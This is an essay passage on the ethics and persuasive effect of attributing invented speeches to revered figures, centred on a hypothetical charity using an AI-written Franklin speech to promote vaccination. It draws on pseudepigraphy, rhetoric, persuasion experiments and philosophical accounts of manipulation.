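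Salvian first suggests that the question is pointless, because a reader who profits from a book gains nothing more by knowing who wrote it. He then appeals to modesty, citing Christ's instruction to do good in secret. But his main reason is that the author was a nobody. He complains that people in his day cared more about who was speaking than about what he said. In Haefner's translation, "a statement is commonly taken to be worth what its author is worth". Salvian thought this was a foolish way to judge a book and did not want a useful one to fail because of it.

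The charity could defend version 2 of its vaccination speech, the unlabelled one, in the same way. It might say that parents should weigh the medical evidence no matter who presents it, but in practice they will listen to Franklin and ignore a press officer, so his name only makes up for their prejudice. But this defence works just as well for bad advice. Salvian was sure his message was sound, as is nearly everyone who writes a tract, and a reader who trusts "Timothy" has no way to tell whether the writer is right.

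Salvian also had to explain why he chose the name Timothy. He says that it means "honour of God", and that he was following the evangelist Luke, who addressed his books to "Theophilus", or "love of God". Ehrman finds this inconsistent, because a symbolic pen name would not have helped the author if he needed a name with authority. Pearse (2013), in *Why did Salvian place the name of Timothy at the head*, is more sympathetic and suggests that in a snobbish society an unidentified author might get a hearing that someone known to be unimportant would not. This would explain why Salvian hid his own name but not why he wrote like an apostle, and Pearse admits that both the name and the address to the whole Church suggest an apostle.

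By Salvian's own account, the tract would have had less influence if readers had known who wrote it, so it counts as pseudepigraphy under the test above. He may still have tried to frame it as the work of a contemporary. His reply to Salonius states that the author is a man of the present day, and Pearse thinks Salvian placed the reply at the front of the tract before circulating it. If so, it was later lost from some copies, while every copy names Timothy as the author (Pearse, 2013, *Some notes on the transmission of Salvian’s “Ad Ecclesiam” and Letter 9*). An editor near Basel published the tract in 1528 as the work of "Bishop Timotheus", according to a passage that Pearse quotes in *Two opinions on Salvian’s Letter 9*.

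### Did ancient readers mind?

Salvian would have a better defence if writing in a revered name had been an accepted custom, but Ehrman thinks it was not. In *Why Would a Christian Author Lie About Who He Was* he points out that ancient critics called such books "lies", or books "inscribed with a lie". Writers could also be punished. Haefner quotes the early Christian author Tertullian on a priest in Asia who had written a book about Paul under Paul's name. Tertullian had his own reason for telling the story, because some women were citing the book as permission to teach and baptise. In his account, the priest confessed that he had written it out of love for Paul, but still lost his post.

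By Ehrman's estimate, a significant majority of scholars believe the practice was generally accepted, but he knows of only one ancient sentence that might support them. In it, the philosopher Iamblichus, writing about 800 years after Pythagoras, praises Pythagoras's followers for crediting their discoveries to their master. *If You Can Change Your Name, You Can Write* quotes a different tradition, which calls the people who forged books in Pythagoras's name criminals. Tertullian said that a pupil's work may count as his master's, but he was discussing the Gospel of Mark, which Mark had not signed as Peter.

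The case for a convention is stronger when it starts from how people learned to write. Schoolboys composed speeches for dead heroes, and some kept imitating great authors as adults. Bonar (2025), in *The Author in Early Christian Literature*, reports a proposal by Hindy Najman and Irene Peirano Garrison to treat many of the resulting texts as "creative acts of interpretation" rather than forgeries, a word that implies an intent to deceive. Coogan and Moss (2024), in *The Textual Demiurge*, argue that both sides wrongly picture a single author at a desk. Enslaved secretaries drafted and edited much of what powerful Romans issued as their own, so writing in somebody else's name cannot be enough to make a text a forgery. But those Romans were alive and wanted the work done, while Paul's companion Timothy had been dead for centuries and had no say in the use of his name.

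Lincicum, in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Patristics*, a review of Ehrman's main book on the subject, agrees with him that audiences almost never knew the attribution was false. The surviving complaints cannot prove this by themselves, because readers who did not mind had little reason to write about it. Salvian's reply is better evidence, because a priest who had to justify himself to a bishop would surely have mentioned an accepted custom if there had been one, and Salvian never does. But he wrote in the fifth century, and Haefner warns against drawing firm conclusions from him about New Testament times.

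Ehrman also separates a forger's intention from his motive. The priest in Asia intended readers to believe that Paul had written the book, and his motive was love of Paul. The charity in version 2 would likewise intend to deceive parents, and its motive would be to protect their children. The dispute over whether such a motive can excuse the deception goes back at least to Plato's "noble lie".

### Two American speeches

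In August 1826 the politician Daniel Webster gave a eulogy in Boston for John Adams and Thomas Jefferson, who had both died on 4 July. Adams had argued for independence in Congress fifty years earlier, but behind closed doors, and nobody had recorded his words, so Webster made up a speech for him. He introduced it by saying that everyone knew Adams's opinions and character, and by describing how Adams "would" begin. The speech opens with "Sink or swim, live or die, survive or perish", a phrase that Adams remembered using in a conversation in 1774. It became a favourite for schoolchildren to recite without the rest of the eulogy. People wrote to Webster to ask whether it was genuine, and twenty years later he was still explaining that he had written it himself.

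Patrick Henry did give a speech in March 1775 urging Virginia to arm itself against Britain, but no text of it from the time survives. The version that ends "give me liberty, or give me death" comes from William Wirt's 1817 biography, which relied on what listeners could remember some forty years later. Historians still disagree about how much of the wording is Henry's, though most people who quote the last line don't know it is in doubt. Wirt was attempting roughly what Thucydides had done, and his readers have the same difficulty telling memory from reconstruction.

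### How a frame gets lost

Perry's, Salvian's and Webster's frames were all separate from the speeches. Perry's would have been a line in the credits, Salvian's was a covering letter, and Webster's was a few sentences of introduction. Anyone who copied only the speech left out the frame, and could do so without changing a word or intending to mislead. The speaker's name stayed because it was a large part of why people copied the speech.

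The most quotable lines spread furthest, and they are often invented. Perry was writing in the 1970s for people who cared about the environment, so he could give them exactly what they wanted to hear, whereas Seattle was talking to a governor about land. Professor Buzzkill's *Chief Seattle’s Famous Speech* finds the ecological sayings on posters, photographs and monuments, but the chief's request for Dr Maynard's medicine has not spread in this way.

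People who pass on a text may also make it look more genuine. They turned Perry's film script into a letter, then added a date and a president as its recipient. They also remove small doubts. In Smith's version, the chief says that his people and the settlers may be brothers after all, but a caption in American Heritage's *Chief Seattle Speaks to the Ages* (2026) has him telling the settlers that "we are brothers, after all".

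The clip in version 3 of the vaccination example leaves out its presenter in the same way. The Seattle text took months to go from a film script to a letter to the president, but a parent with a phone could make the clip in a minute.

The charity can make this less likely by having the speech itself show that it is invented. Opening with "if Franklin were here", as Cicero did with his country, helps only until somebody cuts the opening. Anachronisms are not a reliable warning either, since thousands of people read about the buffalo and the trains without noticing anything wrong. A safer method is to put the disclosure in the sentence that people will want to quote. To give an invented example, the script might have him say, "I died before there was a vaccine, but I know what it is to wait too long." Even then, someone could quote only the second half.

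## What a respected name adds to an argument

It is often sensible to judge a statement by who made it, though Salvian thought this foolish. A parent who cannot follow a clinical trial has good reason to ask whether a doctor or a neighbour is recommending the vaccine, because doctors are right about vaccines more often. This works only if the doctor knows the subject and really did recommend the vaccine. When an AI system writes a speech in Franklin's voice recommending a vaccine, Franklin has not recommended it, but his name may still sway parents. Logic can settle how much the name should sway them, but only experiments can show how much it does, and psychologists have been running such experiments since at least the 1930s.

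### Aristotle on character and witnesses

In *Rhetoric*, Aristotle says a speech can persuade through the speaker's character, the feelings it stirs in the audience or its arguments. He thinks character may be the most effective. He says people believe a good man more readily on any subject, and that this is "absolutely true where exact certainty is impossible and opinions are divided". A parent who has heard two confident people disagree about childhood vaccination may see it as such a subject, even though doctors don't.

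The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains in *Aristotle's Rhetoric* that a speaker must display good sense, good character and goodwill towards the listeners to earn this trust. Listeners may suspect the aims of a clever speaker who lacks the other two qualities, and they may suspect that a clever and decent speaker who doesn't care about them is withholding the best advice. Walton (2014), in *On a Razor's Edge*, cites interviews in which Australian ministers, ministerial advisers and civil servants described looking for similar qualities in the researchers they consult. They wanted competence, integrity and benevolence, though by benevolence they meant commitment to the policy reform agenda.

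Aristotle insists that speakers should win this trust by what they say, not by what people already thought of them. He is describing the art of speaking, which can't supply a reputation. By his rule, the charity's speech is odd because it would display Franklin's good sense and goodwill towards parents, when it is the charity's staff who want the parents' trust. A parent who listened carefully would be judging Franklin's character instead of theirs.

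Aristotle deals with the famous dead separately, later in the first book of *Rhetoric*, when he discusses evidence that exists before the speaker starts work, such as laws, contracts and witnesses. He calls some witnesses "ancient", meaning poets and other notable people whose judgements everyone knows. The Athenians cited Homer to support their case about Salamis. When Cleophon prosecuted Critias, he argued that the family had long lacked discipline by quoting a verse in which Solon had told a red-haired Critias to obey his father. Aristotle trusts these witnesses more than any others on whether an act is just or useful, "since they cannot be corrupted".

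Aristotle trusted ancient witnesses such as Homer because nobody can bribe them. But Cleophon needed a real verse by Solon about Critias's family, and would have had to do without if Solon hadn't written one. A speaker who can have AI write a new verse in Solon's style doesn't have this limit. Aristotle says speakers use witnesses and invent only their arguments, but a charity that has AI write a speech in Franklin's voice is inventing a witness. Such a witness is easier to corrupt than a living one, who might refuse a bribe or later confess to taking it.

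### Walton's six questions

Logic textbooks traditionally listed the appeal to authority as a fallacy. Walton, a philosopher who studied everyday arguments, treats it as reasonable but defeasible, meaning the conclusion stands until somebody gives a good reason to withdraw it. In his earliest version, the argument has three premises: a source is an expert in some field, the source asserts a claim, and the claim belongs to that field. The conclusion is that people may plausibly take the claim to be true.

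Walton then lists six questions a listener should ask. Once a listener asks one, the argument lapses until someone answers it adequately. The table applies the questions to what Franklin printed about inoculation and to the speech the charity wants.

| Walton's question | What Franklin printed on inoculation | An invented Franklin speech on vaccines |
|---|---|---|
| How credible is the source as an expert? | A layman who had studied the figures | The same layman, more than two centuries out of date |
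| Is the claim in his field? | Close to it | No, vaccination came after his death |
| What did he assert that implies the claim? | His own printed words | Nothing |
| Is he personally reliable? | He admits a painful mistake | This depends on the charity and its AI system |
| Do other experts agree? | Not all did in his day | Yes, but they can speak for themselves |
| Does he have evidence? | Yes, the death rates in his almanac | The evidence is modern and other people gathered it |

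The speech does worst on the third question. Franklin asserted nothing about vaccines, so the argument lacks a premise, however good the imitation is. This doesn't make the claim false. Walton gives an example using software that maps arguments. An expert's opinion supports the view that an apparently ancient Greek statue is genuine, and then a counterargument defeats one of the premises. The program marks the conclusion as undecided, because the statue may still be genuine. Likewise, a parent who discovers that Franklin never gave the speech should return to whatever she believed about the vaccine before she heard it. In practice she may end up more suspicious than she began, with some reason, since she has learned something about the people recommending the vaccine.

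A label changes the argument. If the presenter says that Franklin would have supported vaccination, listeners can ask what he wrote that makes this likely, and the presenter can answer by reading out Franklin's passage about his son.

### Expertise and moral standing

Walton's original questions include whether the source is really an expert or only popular. The distinction is easy to miss with revered figures, because people admire them for several things at once. Franklin had some claim to expertise on smallpox in 1750, when he was printing death rates, but any nurse now knows far more than he did. He still has the standing of a father who lost a child and wrote honestly about his regret. That supports his point that parents who hold back may regret it as bitterly as parents who act, but it doesn't support a claim about side effects or the right age for a second dose.

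Gandhi has more moral standing than Franklin with most audiences, but he was wrong about smallpox. His sincerity, normally a reason to trust a witness, shows only that he believed what he said. His record does make him worth hearing on whether a government may force medical treatment on people whose conscience forbids it. Aristotle similarly wants people who took some risk in giving evidence to testify about what happened, and detached people of good judgement to say whether it was right.

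A parent who hears a good man grieve for his son and then say that the vaccine is safe can easily extend her respect for his grief to the medical claim. Walton calls this the halo effect of authority. He adds that a clever speaker can exploit people's deference by making anyone who questions the expert look presumptuous. Interrupting a bereaved father at a public meeting is probably even harder than interrupting a specialist.

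### How far should the name move anyone?

A small calculation shows exactly how real testimony differs from invented testimony. Suppose a parent thinks a medical claim is equally likely to be true or false, so her belief in it is 0.5. Then a well-informed person tells her it is true. If such a person would say this 80% of the time when the claim is true and 20% of the time when it is false, the testimony is four times as likely if the claim is true. Multiplying her initial odds of 1:1 by four gives 4:1, so her belief should rise to 0.8.

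Now suppose she hears a speech that an AI system wrote to order. The system would have written an equally moving speech for the other side if asked, and either side can ask for one whether or not the claim is true. She is therefore as likely to hear the speech if the claim is false as if it is true, so the odds stay at 1 to 1 and her belief should stay at 0.5. A better imitation of Franklin doesn't change this. If the speech contains statistics she can check, those should count, but they would count as much in a press officer's leaflet.

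The real case may lie in between, because the writer may have studied Franklin carefully. If the speech has a 0.25 chance of reflecting his informed view (what he would conclude if he knew today's evidence) and a 0.75 chance of being written to order, her belief should be 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.575. That is an increase of 0.075, a quarter of the 0.3 increase that Franklin's real opinion would have produced.

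Even 0.575 is too high. It would be correct if whoever ordered the speech was as likely to want one against the claim as one for it, but the charity would only have ordered one in favour. A writer who followed Franklin's views would sometimes have written a speech against the claim, so a favourable speech is evidence that the order decided the content. If, before anyone saw the speech, there was a 0.25 chance that the writer had followed Franklin's views, the correct figure is about 0.54.

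The starting assumption may also overstate how reliable real experts are. Walton discusses a book in which Freedman concludes that about two thirds of the findings published in leading medical journals turned out to be wrong, and a paper in which Mizrahi argues that experts do only slightly better than chance. If experts were right 55% of the time, a real expert's opinion should raise the parent's belief only from 0.5 to 0.55. Walton does not go as far as Mizrahi, and thinks that an expert's opinion gains strength with every critical question that somebody answers well. But if Mizrahi is right, the charity has even less to gain honestly from an expert's name.

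Better technology could raise the 0.25. Suppose it reached 1, and the AI system never attributed to Franklin anything he would not have thought. The system's only sources for his opinions would still be his writings and what others wrote about him, so a faithful imitation would repeat what is already in the record. A parent who didn't know the record would learn something from it, but she could learn the same thing in under a minute by reading the genuine passage, without having to trust an imitation.

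A parent who already knew the passage and had raised her belief to 0.8 because of it should not raise it again when she hears the speech. If she mistakes the speech for a second, independent opinion, she will multiply the odds by four again and reach 16 to 1, or about 0.94. The chatbot in version 4 makes this mistake easy because it can reword one paragraph of the *Autobiography* every time she asks a question.

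### Early experiments on names and quotations

In 1936 the psychologist Irving Lorge published an experiment on how the name under a quotation affects people's agreement with it. Participants rated their agreement with 50 quotations on a five-point scale. Each quotation had two public figures' names under it, and participants had to pick the real author. About a month later they rated the quotations again, with only one name under each. They had also reported how much they respected each person's political opinions. The same quotation tended to get a higher rating under a more respected name.

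Muzafer Sherif asked students to rank prose passages by quality. One writer had written them all, but Sherif put a well-known author's name on each. The students gave higher ranks to the passages with the more admired names.

Lorge concluded that people were giving a new value to an unchanged statement. Solomon Asch, later famous for his conformity experiments, disagreed. He thought the name changed what people took the statement to mean, so they were judging a different statement. To test this, he gave two groups of students the same statements attributed to different people and asked them to explain what each one meant. In the best-known version, the name was either Thomas Jefferson or Lenin. Another statement was that the old capitalism of low wages and resistance to collective bargaining had gone for good. Students who thought a union leader called Bridges had written it read it as a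 list of what workers had won and a resolve to defend it, while those who thought it was by Johnston, the president of the US Chamber of Commerce, read it as a policy for enlightened businessmen.

Asch also distrusted how others had run such experiments. Sherif's students had to rank passages that barely differed, so they may have used the names to guess which answers he expected. In *Opinion and Social Pressure*, Asch wondered whether enthusiasm for a theory had made the investigators the suggestible ones. He rejected the assumption that anyone can sell an idea, whatever its merits, by attaching prestige to it.

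Asch's account makes the public look more sensible than Lorge's does, but it makes false attribution look worse. On Lorge's view, a false name adds undeserved weight to a message that people otherwise understand. On Asch's, people misunderstand the message because they reason well from a false premise. "I know what it is to wait too long" is a slogan when a press officer says it, but when the words are attributed to Franklin, they refer to the death of his child. The effect would be stronger with Gandhi, because if he recommended vaccination, it would mean that a determined opponent had changed his mind. People rightly give extra weight to a witness who speaks against his own side, and a false attribution to Gandhi would gain that weight dishonestly.

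### How long the effect of a source lasts

Hovland and Weiss (1951) looked at trust more generally, and at what happens to it over time. They chose four disputed topics, including whether shops should keep selling antihistamine drugs without a prescription. For each topic they prepared one article on each side, and credited each article to a trustworthy source for some readers and an untrustworthy one for others. They measured opinions after the reading and again a month later.

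Macmillan's *The Sleeper Effect*, a textbook summary, describes a study in which people were at first more likely to move towards an article's view if they trusted its source. Four weeks later, the less credible sources had changed as many minds as the credible ones. The usual explanation is that people remember an argument for longer than they remember where it came from.

Psychologists use the phrase "sleeper effect" for two patterns. In the strict sense, a message from a distrusted source becomes more persuasive over time. In the relative sense, a trusted source's message becomes less persuasive while the distrusted source's message, which was less persuasive to begin with, stays about level. Pratkanis, Greenwald and colleagues drew this distinction in a 1988 paper. In the early experiments, the trusted source's decline was usually the statistically significant change, and a real rise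 for the distrusted source proved hard to find.

The decline alone matters to the charity. If Franklin's name works as a trusted source did in 1951, it would help most with a parent who books an appointment that week, and much less with one who decides a month later, when the arguments would have to persuade without him. People may also forget the label on an open speech but remember the words. Some who heard version 1 would then have the facts right at first and later come to hold the false belief of version 2. This is a guess based on the usual explanation of the decline, and an inexpensive follow-up survey could test it.

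### Experiments with revived speakers

In *Let the Dead Talk* (2023), the study closest to a charity's use of the dead, Hang Lu and Haoran Chu tested deepfake videos of people killed by drunk driving and domestic violence, made for a good cause. Kumar (2023), in *Deepfakes for Good*, reports from a talk by Lu that the videos lowered support for policy changes on both issues. Viewers who found the video realistic, identified with the victim, or felt compassion or surprise were more likely to support the policies. Whether they thought the video desecrated the dead made no difference to their support.

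So the videos could stir the feelings that campaigners want and still do harm overall, and a charity shouldn't assume that a video of a dead person talking will at least be effective. But the speakers were victims, and audiences respond to them because of what happened to them. They were not long-admired figures like Franklin, so the result may not apply to him.

Two later experiments used famous figures, Albert Einstein and Marie Curie. In *Resurrecting Historical Figures*, 813 people either watched a deepfake video of one of the two scientists telling his or her life story or read the same words as text. The readers became more absorbed in the story than the viewers did. A statistical model linked absorption to how realistic and credible people found the story, how much they enjoyed it, whether they would share it and how far they identified with the speaker.

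Soto-Sanfiel and Fu (2026), in *Deepfaking the Past*, ran a similar comparison with 332 Americans in two sessions a week apart. People who read the account remembered more of it and thought it truer than people who watched the video, both immediately and a week later. Belief in the account fell over the week in both groups, but faster among viewers. People aged 18 to 29 remembered the least and gave the lowest ratings for truth. Soto-Sanfiel and Fu conclude that people who think analytically resist deepfakes, but they also found that people who enjoy hard thinking rated the accounts as truer in both formats.

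The charity may therefore persuade people better with a page of text than with an expensive talking portrait. This is also a problem for European regulation, because the duty to label deepfakes covers the video but not the text.

Neither experiment shows what the famous name contributed, because everyone in both groups met Einstein or Curie. The larger study comes closest to comparing names. Its participants identified with Einstein more than with Curie and enjoyed his story more. *When Seeing Is Not Believing*, another version of the same paper, suggests that the effect of such revivals depends on the figure's cultural resonance. That may be so, but the difference could also come from the scientists' different life stories. Life stories are also a mild test, because they don't call for any action from the audience.

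Scherer, in *Funny deepfake videos can reduce misinformation beliefs*, describes an experiment in which 1,346 people watched one of four videos of Donald Trump. Three were deepfakes in which he took back false statements about wind energy, seriously, with biting satire or with gentler humour. The fourth was a real video of him discussing government spending. All three deepfakes reduced false beliefs about wind energy compared with the real video, although nearly 80% of participants recognised the deepfake as fake. Among people who liked Trump, the gentler humour worked best.

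This is the most encouraging result for open speech, because it suggests that a fake can correct a false belief without fooling most of its audience. But the average fall in that belief across all viewers could come partly from the fifth or so who failed to spot the fake, so it matters whether the effect holds among the others. The control video also contained nothing about wind energy, so the deepfakes may have worked because they gave people the facts, and an unknown presenter might have done as well with the same script.

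Trump was also retracting his own claims, which gave the words a meaning they could not have had from anyone else. The charity's parallel would be the Gandhi speech, in which a famous opponent recants. The experiment suggests that such a speech might work, but it has no bearing on whether the speech would be fair to Gandhi.

| Experiment | What differed between the groups | Does it test a revered name? |
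|---|---|---|
| Lorge, Asch | The name under the same words | Yes, for short quotations |
| Hovland and Weiss | A trusted or distrusted source for the same article | No, it tests credibility in general |
| Lu and Chu | The use of deepfaked victims | No, the speakers were not revered |
| *Resurrecting Historical Figures* | Video or text | No, every speaker was famous |
| Soto-Sanfiel and Fu | Video or text | No, every speaker was famous |
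| Wind energy | A deepfake retraction or an unrelated real video | No, he was a living politician retracting his own claims |

The oldest experiments are the most relevant to borrowed authority, because Lorge and Asch kept the words the same and changed the name. The newer ones show dead people speaking but include no version of the speech without the famous speaker. A charity could fill this gap by giving three groups of parents the same script, attributed to an unnamed writer, a living doctor, or a Franklin openly presented as invented. A fourth group could hear Franklin's genuine passage. A month later, the charity could ask the parents whether they had booked an appointment and who they thought had written the words.

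### Tests of labels

Lu and a colleague, Yuan, have also tested disclaimers. They showed people a deepfake parody connected with climate change, either with or without a notice that it was a deepfake, and then the original video. Kumar reports that the parody did little good compared with the original, but that the version with the notice appeared to increase policy support more than the version without it. In this case, at least, disclosing the deepfake didn't hurt the campaign. But viewers expect a parody to be fake, and the notice may have helped them get the joke.

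A 2023 study by Karinshak and colleagues, cited in *I understand your perspective* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026), points the other way. People often rated pro-vaccination messages by AI as more persuasive than messages by human authors, unless the AI messages were explicitly labelled as such. The ratings measured how persuasive a message seemed, so they don't show that a label would stop anyone from getting vaccinated.

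The finding may mean that part of the unlabelled messages' appeal came from readers' assumption that a person had written them. A charity has no right to that part, even if the finding could also be read as a reason to leave the label off. The label in version 1 would also have to tell parents that the words are not Franklin's, and neither study tested the effect of saying so. People may mind this less than AI, since they are used to actors playing historical figures, or they may mind it more.

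### Does an AI system need the name?

AI systems can persuade people without pretending to be anyone. In an experiment by Costello and colleagues (2024), people who believed in a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, which answered each person's reasons with evidence. Dönmez and Falenska report that belief in the theories fell by 20%. Conspiracy believers are hard to persuade, and no revered figure took part. Researchers have since studied AI persuasion in other settings, including political communication (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025).

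Dönmez and Falenska compared AI with successful human persuaders on ChangeMyView, an online forum where users post an opinion and award a mark to any reply that changes their mind. They had three models reply to the same posts, then showed paid raters an AI reply beside a human one that had earned the mark. The raters judged the AI reply more likely to change the poster's mind in 83% of cases. They were guessing about someone else's mind, and the human replies had already succeeded, so the figure reflects what people find persuasive rather than how many opinions changed. However, the three models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B) are far weaker than today's.

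Nearly all the AI replies expressed trust in the poster, often by opening with a phrase like "I understand your perspective". Expressing trust was among the rarest traits in the successful human replies, which more often offered knowledge or pointed to something the two people had in common. A model can therefore seem to have some of the goodwill that Aristotle asked for, whether or not it actually has any, without borrowing anybody's character.

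Models also rely heavily on argument when nobody has told them to persuade. Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, simulated 6,000 conversations with five models on questions taken from Reddit and compared the answers with popular human replies to the same questions. Logical appeals appeared in 68.9% of the AI turns and 22.6% of the human replies. People used negative emotion and testimony from non-experts more than the models did. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the five models, did most of the classifying, including of its own answers. The categories are also broad enough to include ordinary explanation, since all but three of the 7,657 AI turns counted as persuasive in some way. The study measured the use of techniques, so it can't show which of them change minds.

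These findings weaken the practical case for borrowing Franklin's name. The chatbot in version 4 would persuade parents largely by answering each one's own worry with relevant evidence, which it could do under the charity's name. Dönmez and Falenska also cite an experiment in which ChatGPT's messages were more persuasive when it tailored them to the reader's psychology. Such tailoring doesn't require Franklin's name either, though it raises its own questions about manipulation.

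Unlike a model, Franklin offers a non-expert's testimony about his own experience as a parent who waited too long. Living parents can give that testimony truthfully. A mother who regrets putting off a vaccination can speak at the charity's meeting, and when somebody asks Walton's question about what she actually asserted, she can answer it.

Some parents, such as the father in version 4 who distrusts doctors, might listen only to Franklin. No experiment has measured how many such parents there are, or whether they would still listen after reading a label. For them, the charity can use Franklin's own account of his son's death instead of inventing words for him.

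## When attributed speech counts as manipulation

Most people would say the charity was manipulating parents if it played Franklin's genuine words over a picture of a child's coffin. Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with such influence, and many prefer a definition of manipulation that leaves open whether it is always wrong.

The American philosopher Robert Noggle surveys rival definitions of manipulation in *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He imagines a man, Irving, who has failed to change a woman's mind by giving her reasons. Irving might now charm her, exaggerate, make her feel guilty, nag, sulk or play on her fears. People commonly call all of these manipulation, but it is hard to say what they have in common.

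### Definitions that start from the listener

One common idea is that manipulation bypasses reason, but hardly any influence does so as completely as the usual example, subliminal advertising. If a "Drink Coke" message too brief to notice could really send people to the shop, they would go without thinking about it at all. By contrast, a teenager who starts smoking because of peer pressure may have thought hard about what his friends will say.

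Joseph Raz defined manipulation more loosely, writing that it "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". But if any non-rational influence counts as perverting a decision, this definition is too broad, because it includes graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for a job interview. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, adds the example of testimony. People often accept what a credible source tells them without consciously reasoning about it, yet we don't think a doctor manipulates every patient who takes her advice.

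In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. They consider an influence covert if people aren't conscious of it and "couldn't easily become aware of" it. One case that worried them, described in *Online Manipulation* (2019), was that Facebook let advertisers reach vulnerable teenagers when they felt "worthless".

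The best counterexample to the definition of manipulation as hidden influence comes from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, whom Klenk quotes at length in *(Online) Manipulation*. Janice has booked a trip to New York. Her father thinks the city is too dangerous, and he spends a weekend telling her that he and her mother will be sick with fear. Janice can see what he is doing, but she feels so guilty that she cancels. Klenk also thinks the definition wrongly puts the burden on victims, because it encourages regulators to train them to spot manipulation instead of stopping the manipulators.

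Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, has proposed a legal right against manipulation, which needs only an approximate definition. His *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2015) calls an action manipulative if it fails to "sufficiently engage or appeal to" people's ability to reflect and deliberate before they choose. *Defining Manipulation* (2025), which summarizes a chapter of his book on the subject, changes the verb, describing influence that "does not respect its victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice". His starting examples include a hotel that advertises rooms at "just $200 a night" and then adds $90 in fees, and a government that puts frightening pictures on cigarette packets.

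The change of verb deals with one kind of counterexample. A passenger who screams at a driver to brake gives her no time to deliberate, so the 2015 wording would arguably make him a manipulator. He does respect her ability to choose, since she would choose to avoid the crash herself. But "respect" is vague, and people who disagree about the picture of the coffin will probably also disagree about whether showing it is respectful.

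Most philosophers who write about pressure claim only that it is one form of manipulation, though some define manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a patient who is not convinced that he needs a drug but takes it because his doctor would be upset if he refused. People can also be manipulated without pressure. In Shakespeare's play, Iago destroys Othello by feeding his jealousy and doesn't need to pressure him to do anything.

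### Definitions that start from the speaker

The trickery account of manipulation takes Iago as its model. In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) defined manipulative action as trying to make a person's beliefs, desires or emotions "fall short" of the ideals that govern them. Ideally, the beliefs a person attends to are true and relevant, her desires follow what she thinks she has most reason to do, and her emotions suit the situation. This definition covers much more than lying. In one of Noggle's cases, Satan tempts the fasting Christ in the wilderness by truthfully reminding him that he is hungry and could turn the stones into bread.

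Nagging is harder to explain with Noggle's original account, because a father who buys his daughter a phone after weeks of nagging may have no false beliefs or misplaced feelings. In 2020 Noggle revised the account, mainly to cover cases of pressure like this one, and defined manipulation as inducing a mistake. In a 2025 book, he argues that people who give in to pressure make a mistake because they act against their better judgement. Whether all pressure works this way is still disputed.

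Klenk defines manipulation as influence that is meant to work but whose method is not chosen "to reveal reasons" to the person being influenced. For example, many websites run automated tests that show different designs to different visitors and keep whichever sells more. The winning page may make it exhausting to cancel a subscription. The site's owner didn't set out to trick anyone, but didn't care how the page worked either. Klenk first called this carelessness, but in *Rethinking Manipulation* he explains that he now calls it indifference, because the earlier word made manipulators sound lazy.

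Job interviews are also a problem for this definition. An applicant wears a suit to make a good impression, not to reveal reasons to anyone. Klenk would have to call him a manipulator or argue that the suit gives the employer relevant information.

### The four versions of the speech

Suppose all four versions of the vaccination speech use the same script for Franklin, with correct medical claims and a moving passage about his son. In the table, "bypassing reason" has Raz's loose meaning, because almost nothing would count under the strict one.

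| Definition | Version 1: labelled speech | Version 2: passed off as real | Version 3: clip without the label | Version 4: chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | No. Parents can weigh the arguments | Yes. A false witness distorts the decision | Yes. The group relies on the same false witness | Unclear. Some replies inform and others only nudge |
| Hidden influence | No. The presenter explains the source | Yes. The charity hides the source | Unclear. The sharer may not have meant to hide it | Yes, if parents can't tell that it tailors its replies |
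| Trickery | No, if the charity thinks the feelings are fitting | Yes. The charity intends a false belief | Depends on why the sharer cut the presenter | No, unless the charity wants to stir unfitting feelings |
| Indifference | Yes, if the charity chose Franklin only because he works | Yes. It chose the lie because it works | Yes, if the sharer cared only about impact | Yes, if the charity tunes it only to raise bookings |
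| Disrespect for reflective choice | Probably not. Parents know enough to reflect | Yes. Parents can't judge who is advising them | Probably, though the charity may not be at fault | Yes, if it works on each parent's private fears |
| Pressure | No. Parents can ignore him at no cost | No, for the same reason | No, unless the group shames doubters | Yes, if Franklin keeps nagging |

Version 2 is manipulation under every definition except the one based on pressure, and those who write about pressure don't claim that it is the only kind of manipulation. Sunstein (2025), in *Epilogue*, similarly writes that deepfakes in general "might well be manipulative; often they are". A strict reading of "bypassing reason" would exclude version 2, because the parents reason quite well from a false premise, and that exclusion is a good argument against the strict reading.

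The parents are in the same position in version 3 as in version 2, so anyone who looks only at the effect on them will give the same answer for both. Noggle's 1996 definition requires an attempt to lead someone astray, and the person who made the clip may only have wanted it to be short. On his account, the parents may have a false belief even though nobody manipulated them.

The definitions disagree most about versions 1 and 4. If manipulation is hidden influence, the answer depends largely on what has to be hidden, and Klenk asks whether that is the intended outcome, the psychological mechanism or the way somebody produced the message. The label in version 1 discloses how the message was produced, and the outcome the charity wants is obvious. But few parents could explain why a dead man's voice affects them more than a leaflet does, so if the mechanism has to be open as well, the influence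 in even version 1 is partly hidden. In version 4, a mother can read the notice that Franklin is an AI character and still not know that the father in the next room is talking to a rather different Franklin.

### When everyone has understood the label

In the most careful form of version 1, a mother in the audience fully understands that an AI system wrote the speech. But she admires Franklin more than any living person, and when she hears his voice say that the vaccine is safe, she stops worrying about side effects, although the speech gives them only one sentence. A week later a friend asks why she booked the appointment, and she answers that Franklin lost his little boy. Nobody has deceived her, but she is now far more confident than the reasons she heard would justify.

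There is a good case that nobody has manipulated her either. As Aristotle taught, all rhetoric uses character and feeling. People who appeal to the Golden Rule ask their listeners to imagine being on the receiving end, which is an appeal to feeling, and it would be strange to call every such appeal manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article also suggests that playing on an audience's emotions in a theatre may not be wrong at all. Everyone at a parents' meeting with a talking Franklin knows that it is partly theatre.

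The mother might also resent the suggestion that she had been manipulated. Sarah Skwire similarly criticized two economists who had written a book on manipulative selling. She thought they were too quick to see manipulation when poorer people made choices they would not have made themselves, and she called this contempt. The mother may already have believed that her fear of side effects was excessive and needed help to overcome it. If so, the speech helped her act on her own judgement.

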